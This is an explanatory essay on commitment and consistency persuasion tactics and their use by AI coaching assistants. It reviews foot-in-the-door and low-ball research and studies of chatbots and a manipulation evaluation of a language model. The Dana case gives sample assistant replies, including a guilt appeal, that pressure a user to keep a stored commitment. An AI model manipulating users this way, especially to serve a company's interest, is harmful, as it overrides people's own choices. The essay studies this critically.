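# Commitment and consistency tactics in AI coaching and goal support

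## What are commitment and consistency tactics in AI coaching?

Commitment and consistency tactics influence people by drawing on most people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done. Marketers, charities and conservation campaigns have long used them. Software that helps people reach goals can use them too, and it has better material than most salespeople because users begin by telling it what they want and it keeps a record. If a user writes in January that she wants to run a 5K in May and later skips a Tuesday run, the app can quote her own words back to her.

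Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, counts consistency among six basic principles of persuasion. In Knowledge@W. P. Carey's *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (2007), an article from his university's business school, he says people want "to be and to be seen as consistent with their existing commitments". People like their actions to fit what they did before. They also infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, which psychologists call self-perception, so someone who signs a petition comes to think of herself as a supporter of the cause. People also care about their reputation and don't like looking erratic or dishonest. Consistency pressure is the push a person feels, from within or from concern for reputation, to act in line with earlier words or deeds. Experiments since the 1960s, mostly using requests such as donating to a charity, broadly support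 the principle.

Isenberg and Brauer (2022), in *Commitment and Consistency*, an encyclopedia entry on the research, adopt an older definition of commitment as the "pledging or binding of the individual to behavioral acts". Their examples range from signing a public pledge to something as small as answering yes to a first question. A commitment differs from a stated goal, which is something the user has told the assistant she wants to achieve or keep doing. "I want to speak Spanish" is a stated goal, while "I'll practise on Monday" is a commitment because it ties the speaker to a particular later act.

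Cialdini argues that commitments bind people most when they are active, public and voluntary. He gives the example of a manager whose employee is always late. Instead of reprimanding him again, the manager gets him to write down why arriving on time fits something he values about the job. A coaching app does something similar in its first five minutes, when it asks a new user to type what she wants and why in her own words. She does this voluntarily, but typing to a machine may not count as public.

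### The four tactics

The simplest tactic is a reminder, in which the assistant repeats something the user said earlier when it is relevant to a choice. The reminder doesn't need to include a new argument. Isenberg and Brauer report that people comply with a request more often when someone first reminds them of an earlier commitment that fits it.

In the foot-in-the-door technique, the persuader gets a yes to a small request and then makes a larger, similar request, which the person is now more likely to grant. In Cialdini's charity example, the small request is to sign a petition and the large one is to give money. In goal support, the requests might be for five minutes of practice today and an hour tomorrow. A related technique is the low-ball, in which the persuader gets agreement to a request and only then reveals everything it requires.

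Pointing out an inconsistency means telling a user that her choice conflicts with her goal. Unlike a reminder, this makes a claim that can be wrong, since a skipped week may do no harm to a goal that has slack in it. The tactic draws on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they notice that their beliefs and actions conflict, and on their drive to reduce it. Isenberg and Brauer note that pointing out such conflicts often gets people to act on their values, but also that people tend to rationalise the offending behaviour, sometimes by changing what they believe. So a user who hears that her choice contradicts her goal may drop the choice, or she may decide that the goal never mattered much.

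Appealing to guilt means making the user feel that she has wronged someone by falling short, whether her family, her past self or the assistant. Isenberg and Brauer do not list guilt among the commitment strategies, but it belongs with them here because it relies on the same gap between what the user said she would do and what she did. An assistant can point out that inconsistency neutrally, while a guilt appeal adds blame. Real messages often mix the tactics, so a reminder in a reproachful tone is partly an appeal to guilt.

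### AI goal support in 2026

Some products exist only to coach. Google Health Coach, for example, came out of preview in May 2026 as part of a subscription that costs $9.99 a month. It runs on Google's Gemini models and works with Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices. It starts with a conversation about the user's goals, starting point and usual obstacles, and builds a weekly plan from the answers. Google says it then provides a morning message about sleep and readiness, a breakdown after each workout, and an evening recap that covers progress towards the plan. Users can change the plan by telling the coach that they are travelling or have hurt a foot, and can end it with a "Leave plan" button at the bottom of the plan's details screen.

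Bloom, a research prototype from Stanford University, is deliberately less directive. Its coaching agent, a cartoon bee called Beebo, opens with motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change rather than supplying them. Matthew Jörke, one of the designers, explains in Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026) that a language model with ordinary instructions wandered off topic, gave unsolicited advice and made assumptions about what the user wanted. The team therefore had one AI agent pick a conversational strategy from a list of eleven, such as an open question or a simple reflection, and a second agent write the message. In a four-week study with 54 people, roughly half used Bloom with the language model and the rest used a version without it that still had goals, weekly plans and reminders. Physical activity rose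 by about the same amount in both groups, but people who used the coach became more satisfied with how active they were and more convinced that physical activity did them good. The study was small and did not test a pushier coach.

General-purpose assistants now do much of this too. Supporting a goal requires memory and a way to message the user first, and the large assistants now have both. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A goal can stay in memory after the user has stopped wanting it. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories "tend to go stale over time", and has built a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews chat history to keep them current. Users can also correct an outdated entry or choose "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references to the information but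 leaves the original source in place.

The ability to message users first is newer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a daily digest with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". OpenAI has since replaced Pulse with scheduled tasks, explaining in *ChatGPT Pulse* that such features proved most useful when users could steer them. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, even a free account can have three active scheduled tasks, with reminders sent by push notification or email. Someone learning Spanish can therefore ask ChatGPT to remind them to practise.

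Personal agents go further, working between conversations and deciding for themselves when something merits a message. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that the company introduced its version, called dots, on September 29, 2026, with the invitation "Give your dot a goal", and began letting dots text some American subscribers unprompted a month later. Anthropic followed in October with a research preview of Claude Duet, which uses the memory in a person's existing Claude account, sends a daily briefing and follows up on threads that have gone quiet, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* reports that Anthropic has promised to let users set how often Duet messages them and about what. Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark compete for the same customers, according to The Indian Express' *What is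 Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

The companies advertise these agents mainly for errands and office work. The example closest to coaching is in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, where a dot suggests a better time for a training run because the user's schedule has changed before her first 5K. The user and the assistant don't disagree in this example, since the suggestion changes the time of the run but not her goal.

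### The case of Dana

In a harder case, Dana tells her assistant in January that she wants to finish a nursing qualification by June and will study four evenings a week. The assistant puts the evenings in her calendar and keeps the conversation in its memory. In March she asks it to clear her study evenings for a month, without saying why.

The assistant could simply clear them. It could also use any of the four tactics, with replies along these lines:

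- Reminding: "In January you told me you wanted to finish the qualification by June, and that you'd study four evenings a week. Do you still want me to clear the month?"
- A small commitment first: "Before I clear anything, would you keep just this Tuesday, for twenty minutes?"
- Pointing out an inconsistency: "That takes out about sixteen study evenings. Clearing them doesn't fit with finishing by June."
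- Appealing to guilt: "You promised yourself you'd do this. After all the work that went into your plan, are you really going to let yourself down now?"

Dana's January message stated a goal (the qualification by June) and a commitment (four evenings a week). Her March request is directly about the commitment. Its effect on the goal depends on things she has not mentioned.

The first reply, the plain reminder, could help or hinder Dana depending on why she wants the evenings back, even though her request would be the same. If she has had a wretched fortnight at work and mainly wants to sleep, she would still be dismayed to reach June without the qualification. The reply reminds her of the date just as she is about to make it harder to meet, and she may decide to clear one week instead of four. But if she spent February on a hospital placement, disliked the work, and has half decided to give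 up nursing, the same reply makes it a little harder for her to leave something she no longer wants, because she has to contradict herself in front of an assistant that has just quoted her.

Whether such a reply helps Dana or holds her back depends on whose goal it is, whether she still has that goal, and how the reply influences her.

The qualification may have been Dana's own idea or her employer's, and the employer may have paid for both the course and the assistant. The company behind the assistant also has an interest if it earns more when she spends more evenings with it. "You don't create a commitment inside people that they don't already have," Cialdini told Knowledge@W. P. Carey. He advises persuaders to look for commitments people have already made and shape the request to match. In his business examples, the request comes from the seller. He concludes that everyone wins, which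 is true when the offer serves what the customer values and doubtful otherwise. A coach that quoted Dana's January goal chiefly to keep her subscribed would be using the same method.

There is often no yes-or-no answer to whether Dana still holds the goal. She might want the qualification as much as ever but have given up on June, or she might still be keen on June but have found that studying four evenings a week was a bad plan. She might not know yet. A request for a month off could fit any of these, and an assistant that relies on a sentence stored in January has a record only of what she wanted then.

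Replies also differ in how they work. One can give Dana a fact she had lost sight of and leave her to weigh it, while another can make clearing the evenings so uncomfortable that she keeps them to end the discomfort. The guilt appeal is closer to the second, but the wording does not always show which is happening. Isenberg and Brauer report that small first requests work best when the person asking explicitly says that the other is free to refuse. If that carries over to an assistant, adding "it's entirely up to you" to the request for twenty minutes on Tuesday could make Dana more likely to say yes, even though it sounds like a way out.

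## Why does an earlier yes change a later choice?

Asking Dana to keep twenty minutes on Tuesday, before clearing the rest of her month, works as a tactic only if a small yes makes a bigger one more likely. Salespeople have long assumed this. The American psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser were probably the first to test it by experiment, and researchers have argued ever since about how to explain their results and how far to trust them.

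### The billboard experiment

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, described two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the famous one, their main request was that householders keep a large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days, even though it would hide most of the house.

Two weeks earlier, a different researcher had approached four of the five groups of residents with a much smaller request. He asked one group to put a three-inch-square sign about safe driving in a window, and another to put up a similar sign reading "Keep California Beautiful". He asked the other two to sign a petition, one for safe driving and one for keeping California beautiful. The fifth group had no earlier visit. The person who later asked about the billboard did not know which group a household belonged to, and acted as though he had no connection to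 the earlier visitor.

According to Dolinski's *Techniques of Social Influence* (2016), 76.0% of the 25 people whose small request matched the large one in both issue (safe driving) and task (displaying a sign) agreed to the billboard. In the other three groups that had received a small request, 47.8%, 47.6% and 47.4% agreed, compared with 16.7% of the 24 people with no earlier request. Even a petition about scenery, presented by a stranger two weeks earlier, was followed by nearly three times the rate of agreement seen in people with no earlier request.

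The groups were small. In the matching group, 19 of 25 people agreed, compared with 4 of 24 in the group with no earlier request, a gap of 59 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 25 + 0.167 × 0.833 / 24), or about 11.4 points, which gives a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) of roughly 37 to 82 points. In the other three groups combined, 30 of 63 people agreed, a gap of 31 points with an interval of about 12 to 50. Both intervals are probably too narrow. *The safe-driving sign study*, Macmillan Learning's close reading of the original paper, reports that Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks of houses to a condition, and neighbours tend to resemble and talk to one another. The experiment is good evidence that the small requests increased agreement, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

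Freedman and Fraser did not report how many people agreed to the small request, and Macmillan Learning also corrects the common retelling that almost everyone did. The study's percentages cover everyone who heard the small request, including those who refused, so strictly speaking the study measured the effect of being asked.

Their other experiment is less famous but more informative about the effect of the first yes. A caller claiming to be from a consumers' group telephoned women at home and asked them to answer a few questions about household soaps. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house to classify its products. Of the women asked the soap questions, 52.8% agreed to the visit, against about 22% of women who had no earlier call. In another group, the caller asked for the interview but, once a woman agreed, said he was only lining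 up respondents. In that group 33.3% agreed to the visit, as did 27.8% of a group that only heard about the organisation. Neither figure was significantly above the 22%. About a third of the women who got the small request refused it, and none of them agreed to the large one. In this experiment, carrying out the small request seems to have mattered more than consenting to it.

### Three explanations

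Freedman and Fraser suspected that doing a small favour changes how people see themselves. A woman who put the little sign in her window would come to see herself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". The social psychologist Daryl Bem soon developed the idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people credit an act to their own attitudes when they can see no convincing outside cause for it. For example, a man who has cycled to work all winter without anyone paying or pushing him concludes that he must like cycling. If self-perception explains the foot-in-the-door technique, the effect should survive a delay and a change of requester, because the new self-image would remain. The effect should disappear if the person had an obvious outside reason for agreeing to the first request.

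Cognitive dissonance theory explains the later yes as a way to relieve discomfort. Signing a petition for safe driving creates no conflict in someone who favours safe driving. The discomfort would start only with the billboard request, because refusing would conflict with what she did two weeks ago. She can relieve it by agreeing, or by deciding that billboards don't make anyone drive better. Dissonance should therefore have the largest effect when the two requests concern the same issue and the person remembers the earlier one, which fits the 76%. It is a weaker explanation for the residents who signed the petition about California's beauty, since nothing in that petition obliges anyone to put up a road-safety sign, especially an ugly one.

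People may also want to look consistent to others. If so, the effect should be strong when the same person makes the second request, and weak or absent when the request comes from a stranger who doesn't know about the earlier yes. The billboard experiment counts against this as the main explanation, since the second requester posed as unconnected with the first. But it doesn't show what happens when the requester was there for the earlier yes and has a record of it, as an assistant with a stored conversation does.

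### Paying for the first yes

Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir tested the prediction about outside reasons in 1979. As Dolinski describes the experiment, an experimenter called people picked at random from the phone book and asked for a five-minute conversation about pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50 for their time. Two days later another experimenter called and asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. In a control group that heard only the second request, 45% agreed, compared with 64.3% after an unpaid first interview and 33.3% after a paid one.

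This is what we would expect if people explain their first yes to themselves. People who agreed without payment will most likely conclude that they are helpful, while those who were paid can attribute their yes to the money. Seymour Uranowitz had found something similar in 1975 without paying participants. He asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping while he looked for something he had lost, which was either a dollar bill or his wallet. Almost anyone would help a man who had lost his wallet, so agreeing to help him reveals little about the helper. When another experimenter then dropped a parcel nearby, 80% of the women who had helped when a dollar was lost told him he had dropped it, compared with 45% of those who had helped when a wallet was lost and 35% of women who had not met the first man.

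Zuckerman's result doesn't settle the matter in favour of self-perception, because dissonance theory predicts much the same thing. A person who took the job for money has a ready excuse for not doing it again for nothing. Self-perception alone would also predict a rate near the control group's 45% for the paid group, whose rate was 12 points lower. The drop may be due to chance, or people paid $1.50 for five minutes may have come to value their time on the phone at that rate, so that 25 minutes for free looked like a poor bargain. The wish to look consistent to others explains little here, since a different experimenter made the second call.

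The finding matters for coaching software because much of it gives users points and badges. A user who accepts a first small task for the points has less reason to conclude that she is someone who likes the task. This extrapolates from telephone interviews, but the research on payment suggests the same effect.

### Does the self-image really change?

Zuckerman and Uranowitz inferred a change in self-image from what people did next. Researchers who tried to measure the change directly had less success. Donald Gorassini and James Olson asked people for a few minutes' help in preparing an experiment, had them rate their own altruism, and then asked for a larger favour. Dolinski reports that the helpers, as a group, rated themselves as more altruistic and agreed to the larger favour more often. But the increase in agreement came from helpers whose self-image had not changed. Those who had come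 to think of themselves as altruists were no more likely than the control group to agree.

Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, knew of one study that linked an earlier yes to a change in self-image, and that change to a later yes. In this 2003 study by Jerry Burger and David Caldwell, participants who wrote and signed a short statement in support of homeless people rated themselves as more altruistic immediately afterwards. Their ratings predicted whether they agreed several days later to join an action to help the homeless. Dolinski cautioned that filling in a questionnaire about their own altruism makes people think about it, so people who never see the questionnaire may not undergo the same change.

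Dolinski's larger objection is that people receive many other requests between the two in the experiment. He had twelve students record every request made of them in a diary, and another twelve report each one to him by text message. The diary group recorded 9.3 requests a day and agreed to 76% of them, while the text-message group reported 11.8 and agreed to 62%. At those rates, the residents of Palo Alto would have heard about 130 to 165 other requests in the two weeks between the small sign and the billboard, and turned down at least thirty. If each yes made them see themselves as a little more altruistic and each no a little less, agreeing to the small sign would have had little effect among so many other answers. Dolinski argues that the self-perception explanation treats participants as though they spent the time between the two requests in a freezer. Californian householders in 1966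 may have heard fewer requests than Polish students in the 2000s, but even a tenth as many would be a problem for the explanation.

In his later book, Dolinski argues that the self-perception happens when the harder request arrives. People do small favours more or less automatically, without asking themselves why. When a harder request makes them hesitate, they may recall that they recently agreed to something similar without anyone making them, and they conclude only then that they are the sort of person who does such things. I know of no decisive test in the studies he discusses, but if he is right, the effect depends largely on whether the person remembers the earlier yes. An assistant can quote it at the moment of hesitation, whereas a human fundraiser has to hope the person remembers.

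### People who like to be consistent

Cialdini attributes the effect to the wish for consistency itself, which some people feel more strongly than others. He, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom developed a questionnaire to measure this wish, the preference for consistency scale, and reported an experiment using it in 1995. A caller asked some participants to spend 60 seconds answering three questions about television programmes, and then to complete a 50-item questionnaire. Others heard only the second request.

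Among people who scored high on the scale, 33 of 50 (66%) agreed after the short questions, compared with 27 of 54 (50%) without them. Low scorers showed no gain, with 68% agreeing after the questions and 71% without them. The technique therefore appears to work only on people who value consistency. Discussions of the subject give this experiment a good deal of weight.

The result deserves somewhat less weight. The 16-point gain among high scorers has a 95% interval of about −3 to 35 points, which includes no effect. The baselines are also odd, because high scorers who heard only the large request were the least willing of the four groups. The short questions only raised high scorers to the level where low scorers already were. The result could mean that consistent people are more open to the foot-in-the-door technique, or that they are warier of a request out of the blue and a short, harmless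 exchange makes them less wary.

### The low-ball

The low-ball tactic is a cleaner test of the effect of a yes, because the person's first yes is to the thing the requester wants. Cialdini, John Cacioppo and two colleagues published three experiments on it in 1978. In the best known, they asked students to take part in a psychology study, and some students learned that it began at seven in the morning only after they had agreed to take part.

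*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) reports that in the three experiments, 52.9%, 60.0% and 60.4% of people complied when they heard about the drawback late, compared with 24.1%, 20.0% and 31.3% when they knew about it from the start. The second experiment had only ten people in each group. The pooled rates across all three were 58% and 28%.

Cialdini's team settled on commitment to the act as the explanation, after testing and rejecting cognitive dissonance and self-perception. Once people have freely agreed to do something, they resist changing their minds, even when the reason for agreeing has gone. The tactic worked only when people were free to refuse the first request. But Burger and Caputo point out that two other explanations fit the same facts. People may feel they owe something to the person they said yes to, or they may worry about looking insincere or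 lazy if they back out.

Later experiments support these social explanations more strongly than the billboard study does. When Burger and Richard Petty had a different person deliver the higher price, the effect shrank or disappeared. Burger and a colleague had the requester interrupt some people before they could say yes aloud, and those people accepted the higher price significantly less often than people who had spoken. This second result doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because an unspoken yes may also commit people less to the act. The first is stronger evidence because the act and its cost stayed the same when the person changed.

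The foot-in-the-door effect can persist when a different person makes the later request, but the low-ball effect largely does not. An earlier yes therefore seems to work in at least two ways. It can change how a person sees herself, which affects how she responds to anybody, and it can make her feel something like a debt to the person who heard it. Experiments with chatbots could test whether people feel any such debt to software.

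### How large is the effect?

In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) combined the results of earlier foot-in-the-door experiments. Even under the best conditions, they found an average correlation of only 0.17 between getting the small request and agreeing to the large one. If half of all the people in an experiment agree, that corresponds to about 58.5% agreeing after a small request and 41.5% without one. In Freedman and Fraser's billboard experiment, 16.7% agreed with no earlier request. A correlation of 0.17 would raise that to about 31%, but Freedman and Fraser got 76%.

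So the most famous result in this literature is also one of the least typical. Other researchers who combined the experiments broadly agree that the effect is real but modest, but they disagree about what explains it. William DeJong (1979) read the evidence as support for self-perception theory. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) covered more studies and thought the case was much less clear. Dillard and colleagues judged the theory to be seriously flawed, partly because they thought that if people learn about themselves from their own efforts, a more demanding first request should produce a larger effect, and it did not. In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) replaced the single explanation with six processes that a small request can set off, including self-perception, consistency, commitment and psychological reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed. These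 processes can work against each other, which he thinks is why the technique sometimes fails and sometimes backfires.

The low-ball does slightly better in published studies. Across 19 comparisons with 1,749 people, Burger and Caputo found that 53.7% complied when the tactic was used and 32.6% when it wasn't, a gap of 21 points. They included only studies from academic journals, which are more likely to publish positive results, so the true gap is probably smaller.

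The foot-in-the-door technique has fared worse in direct replication. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. One reason may be that fewer people agreed to the request as the years went by. Letting half a dozen strange men search the house after a phone call was an unusual thing to agree to in 1966, and it has become more unusual since. When almost no one will agree under any circumstances, the technique has little room to increase agreement. These results don't show that the effect has disappeared, but no one has reproduced one as large as the original, and changes after 2003 can't explain that year's failure in Poland.

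One prediction of dissonance theory has also failed to replicate. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated a standard experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People wrote an essay arguing against their own opinion. Some felt they could refuse, and others had little choice. The theory predicts that those who chose freely should feel more discomfort and shift their opinion further towards the essay's position, but there was no significant difference between the groups. Both groups ended up closer to that position than people who had written about something neutral, so arguing for a view seems to move people towards it whether or not they feel they chose to.

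That result concerns opinions, not agreement to requests, so it doesn't change the foot-in-the-door figures, though it does weaken dissonance as the explanation for them. Induced hypocrisy is a different dissonance procedure and has to be judged on its own evidence.

For an ordinary request, it seems reasonable to guess that an earlier small yes raises the rate of agreement by 10 to 15 percentage points, though any particular attempt could easily produce no gain. An increase of that size would be useful to a business with a million customers, but it is close to useless for predicting what one person will do on a given day.

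### What strengthens the effect and what removes it

The delay between the two requests matters little. Dillard and colleagues found no relation between the delay and the size of the effect, and the average delay in the studies that Beaman and colleagues collected was 4.4 days. The size of the first request is also relatively unimportant, and the effect can occur even when people can't do what was first asked. In one of Dolinski's experiments, a man stopped passers-by in a Polish city and asked the way to a street that did not exist, so nobody could help him. A hundred metres further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag, and 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people whom the man had not stopped.

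It usually makes no difference whether the same person makes both requests, but the result is less predictable when that person makes the second request immediately. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied both the requester and the delay. The technique worked in every combination except the one where the same person asked again immediately. People asked twice in a minute may feel manipulated, or they may feel they have already helped enough. Yet a French team led by Nicolas Guéguen found one of the largest recorded effects with the same requester and no delay. A young woman stopped men in the street and asked them to take home a 45-question survey about food. Only 30% agreed when she asked directly. When she first asked them eight easy questions about odd jobs around the house, 60% agreed if their answers were mostly no, and 83% if they were mostly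 yes. As Dolinski notes, the researchers reported how many men took the survey, not how many filled it in and posted it, and the two numbers can be very different. An assistant is always the same requester and often asks again within seconds, so it would be useful to know which of these results is typical.

The low-ball tactic weakens, and may backfire, when the request rises steeply after the first yes. In a 1989 study, researchers asked people for $2 for the American Cancer Society, and 26.3% gave it. When people first agreed to give $1.50 and were then asked for 50 cents more, 40.5% gave $2. Only 18.9% gave $2 after first agreeing to $1, and 10.8% did after agreeing to 50 cents, well below the rate for a plain request. All four published low-ball comparisons that failed to find higher compliance involved a much larger final request. Burger and Caputo suspect that people notice the trick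 and resent it, or that the low first amount makes the later one seem high, but nobody has tested which explanation is right.

Personal characteristics also matter, though the evidence is thinner. *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (Burger and Guadagno, 2003) reports an experiment in which students with a clear and settled idea of who they were showed the usual effect after signing a letter about aid for the homeless. Children under seven do not seem to show the effect. In a 1987 study, giving up a coupon for poor children did not make five- and six-year-olds more willing to sort coloured paper for sick children a day or two later, but it did make ten- and eleven-year-olds more willing. Younger children may not yet infer what sort of person they are from what they have done.

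For coaching, the most important condition is the subject of the request. Dillard and colleagues concluded that the foot-in-the-door technique needs a prosocial topic, meaning one that benefits other people or a public cause, such as road safety, cancer research or help for the homeless. A five-kilometre run or a Spanish lesson does not obviously qualify. Seeing oneself as a person who helps might lead someone who signed a petition to accept a billboard, but it is not a reason to go running. However, the people in these experiments had no prior wish for a billboard or a survey, whereas someone who has asked an assistant to help her run already wants to do the larger thing. She needs less persuading, and may instead be stopped by the time of day, the weather or tiredness, which these experiments did not set out to study.

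## Do people feel bound by what they tell an AI?

In all of these experiments, a person heard the first yes, but Dana's assistant is a machine. If a small yes works by changing how she sees herself, it should hardly matter whether a friend or an app asked for it. But if it works by creating something like an obligation to whoever heard it, it should work with the assistant only if she can feel obligated to a machine.

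Some researchers have argued since the 1990s that people treat computers much as they treat one another. Reeves and Nass found this in a long series of experiments. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that people answered a polite computer politely, applied their expectations about men and women to computers with gender cues, and favoured a computer on their own team. They did this even when they denied that a computer deserved such treatment, so they were probably not doing it on purpose. The idea that people apply social norms to machines more or less automatically, especially machines that talk, is called the "computers are social actors" hypothesis.

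People who are polite to a machine won't necessarily keep their promises to it. Being polite takes almost no effort, but keeping a commitment may take Dana an evening. If she let a friend down, the friend might be hurt, think less of her, or tell other people. She has little reason to expect any of that from software, and she can also close the app.

But the early experiments mostly involved a single session with a simple computer that kept no memory of the person. An assistant that remembers the plan Dana made in January and messages her in March is more like someone who was there when she made it. The old results might therefore understate the pressure people feel now. They might also overstate it, since people have had thirty more years to get used to requests from computers.

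### A banking chatbot asks twice

Information-systems researchers tested the foot-in-the-door technique with a chatbot in a randomised experiment published online in 2020, before customer-service chatbots ran on large language models. They recruited Germans through Facebook groups and told them to ask a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some participants to rate the conversation from one to five stars. It then asked everyone to fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire on the same subject to help it improve.

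The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. In one version it called itself Alex, spoke in the first person, said hello and goodbye, asked how the user was and reacted to the answer. The other version did none of this.

With the plain chatbot, 63% agreed to the questionnaire when that was the only request, and 77% agreed after giving a star rating. With Alex, the figures were 84% and 95%. Agreement was therefore 14 points higher after the small request with the plain chatbot and 11 points higher with Alex, about what one would expect from the experiments with human requesters. The human-like cues made a larger difference, around 20 points.

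The researchers expected the technique to work better when people felt more of a human presence in the chat, because they would then want to look consistent to the chatbot as well as to themselves. They found no significant effect of this kind and concluded that users were being consistent for their own sake, which would fit the self-image explanation. But the analysis covered only 153 people in four groups, too few to detect anything but a large interaction. Also, 84% of people already said yes to Alex, so asking for a star rating first could not raise that share by much.

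The foot-in-the-door effect is also less certain than the percentages make it appear. Of the 308 people who started, 32 didn't finish and 97 failed a check on whether they had noticed what the chatbot did. The researchers then removed 22 people who had refused to give a star rating and four who found the scenario unrealistic. Removing the refusers makes the comparison unfair, because the star-rating groups lost their least willing members while the other groups, who were never asked for a small favour, kept theirs.

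A rough calculation shows how much leaving out the 22 people who refused to give a star rating could matter. If the four final groups were about equal in size, about 66 of the 76 or 77 people in the star-rating groups agreed to the questionnaire. If the 22 refusers are included and assumed to refuse the questionnaire too, the rate falls to about 67%, compared with about 74% among people who were asked only to do the questionnaire. The two rates would be equal if about seven of the 22 had agreed to the questionnaire. In Freedman and Fraser's household-products experiment, no one who refused the small request agreed to the large one.

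The experiment measured whether people clicked "Yes", and the conversation stopped there, so we also don't know whether they would have done what they agreed to do. The request was for the chatbot's benefit and unrelated to any goal of the user's. I would treat the result as little more than a sign that the technique might work when a machine uses it.

This chatbot recognised what users typed and chose from prepared answers. A language model could quote a user's own words back to her and fit the second request to her reply to the first. Experiments that test this on people are hard to find, even in 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study. It reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy experiments, some participants discussed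 a policy with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one side, and others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then asked whether participants would sign a petition, invited those who would to add a short statement of support, and asked everyone whether they would donate part of their bonus to a campaigning non-profit.

Asking for a signature and then a donation looks like a foot-in-the-door sequence, but the people who read the cards got both requests too, so the experiments don't show how the petition affected donations. People who talked to Gemini were more willing to sign than those who read the cards, with no significant difference in donations. If signing after a chat with an AI bound people tightly, some of the extra signers should have gone on to donate. Perhaps a few did, as the experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Giving up money is also a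 much bigger step than signing an anonymous petition.

### The Cambridge career coach

The most direct evidence on goals that people choose themselves comes from a trial that Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, a preprint they posted in March before peer review. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults, nearly all from Britain or the United States, to one of three ways of setting three career goals for the coming month.

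One group typed in their goals without any help. A second group first answered written questions about their career so far, what energised them, their priorities and the constraints ahead, and checked whether they wanted each goal or merely felt they should have it. They had to spend at least twenty minutes on this. The third group talked to Leon, an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and covered much the same topics in conversation. These sessions lasted 22 minutes on average and ran to 49 messages. Leon also expressed interest in how the goals would go and arranged a later check-in.

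About two weeks later, the app reminded people of their goals and asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I have made a lot of progress toward my goal". The analysis covers the 323 people who finished both sessions and passed the attention checks. On a scale from 1 to 7, average progress was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support.

People who talked to the coach scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than people who had no support (p = 0.016). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the coached group would score higher than one from the unsupported group about 59% of the time, a modest but useful gain from one short conversation. The coached group scored only 0.08 standard deviations higher than the questionnaire group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.54). The Bloom study found similar results for physical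 activity.

People who had talked to Leon, the AI coach, felt more accountable than those who had filled in the questionnaire (d = 0.43) or had no support (d = 0.68). The researchers measured this straight after people set their goals by asking them to rate four statements, one of which was about being "held accountable for achieving my goal by the goal-setting system". Because the researchers assigned people to the coach at random, this is fairly good evidence that a conversation with an AI can make people feel more accountable than a form does.

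The feeling was not strong, though. The reported changes imply that the coached group's average was just under 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical user neither agreed nor disagreed that the system would hold her to account. Two weeks later the average had dropped to 3.32, and the coached group's lead over the questionnaire group had almost disappeared (d = 0.09), though it still scored somewhat higher than the group with no support. In open-ended comments, 13% of the coached group mentioned accountability as a benefit, compared with 18% of the questionnaire group and 14% of those with no support.

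It is also unclear whom people felt answerable to. A participant in a paid study may think of "the goal-setting system" as Leon, the app, or the researchers who will read her answers. The same researchers ran all three groups, so something about the conversation must have added to the feeling of accountability, but Leon's promise of a check-in could have been enough to do that. Someone who expects a question next week may do the work just to have an answer ready. That involves accountability but little consistency pressure, because it doesn't depend on wanting to live up to what she said earlier.

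### Did accountability produce the progress?

Schimpf and colleagues think felt accountability explains what the coach added to written reflection. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which separates the part of a treatment's effect that runs through a measured variable from the rest. People who used the coach scored 0.509 points higher on felt accountability, on average, than people who used the questionnaire. Among people in the same group, each extra point of felt accountability was associated with 0.290 more points of progress. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.15 points, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.31.

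Self-concordance measures how far people pursue a goal because it interests them or matters to them, rather than out of guilt or outside pressure. The coach, Leon, didn't raise it, and in the same analysis its indirect effect was practically zero. On this evidence, Leon did not get people to choose goals that fitted their values better than those they would have chosen alone.

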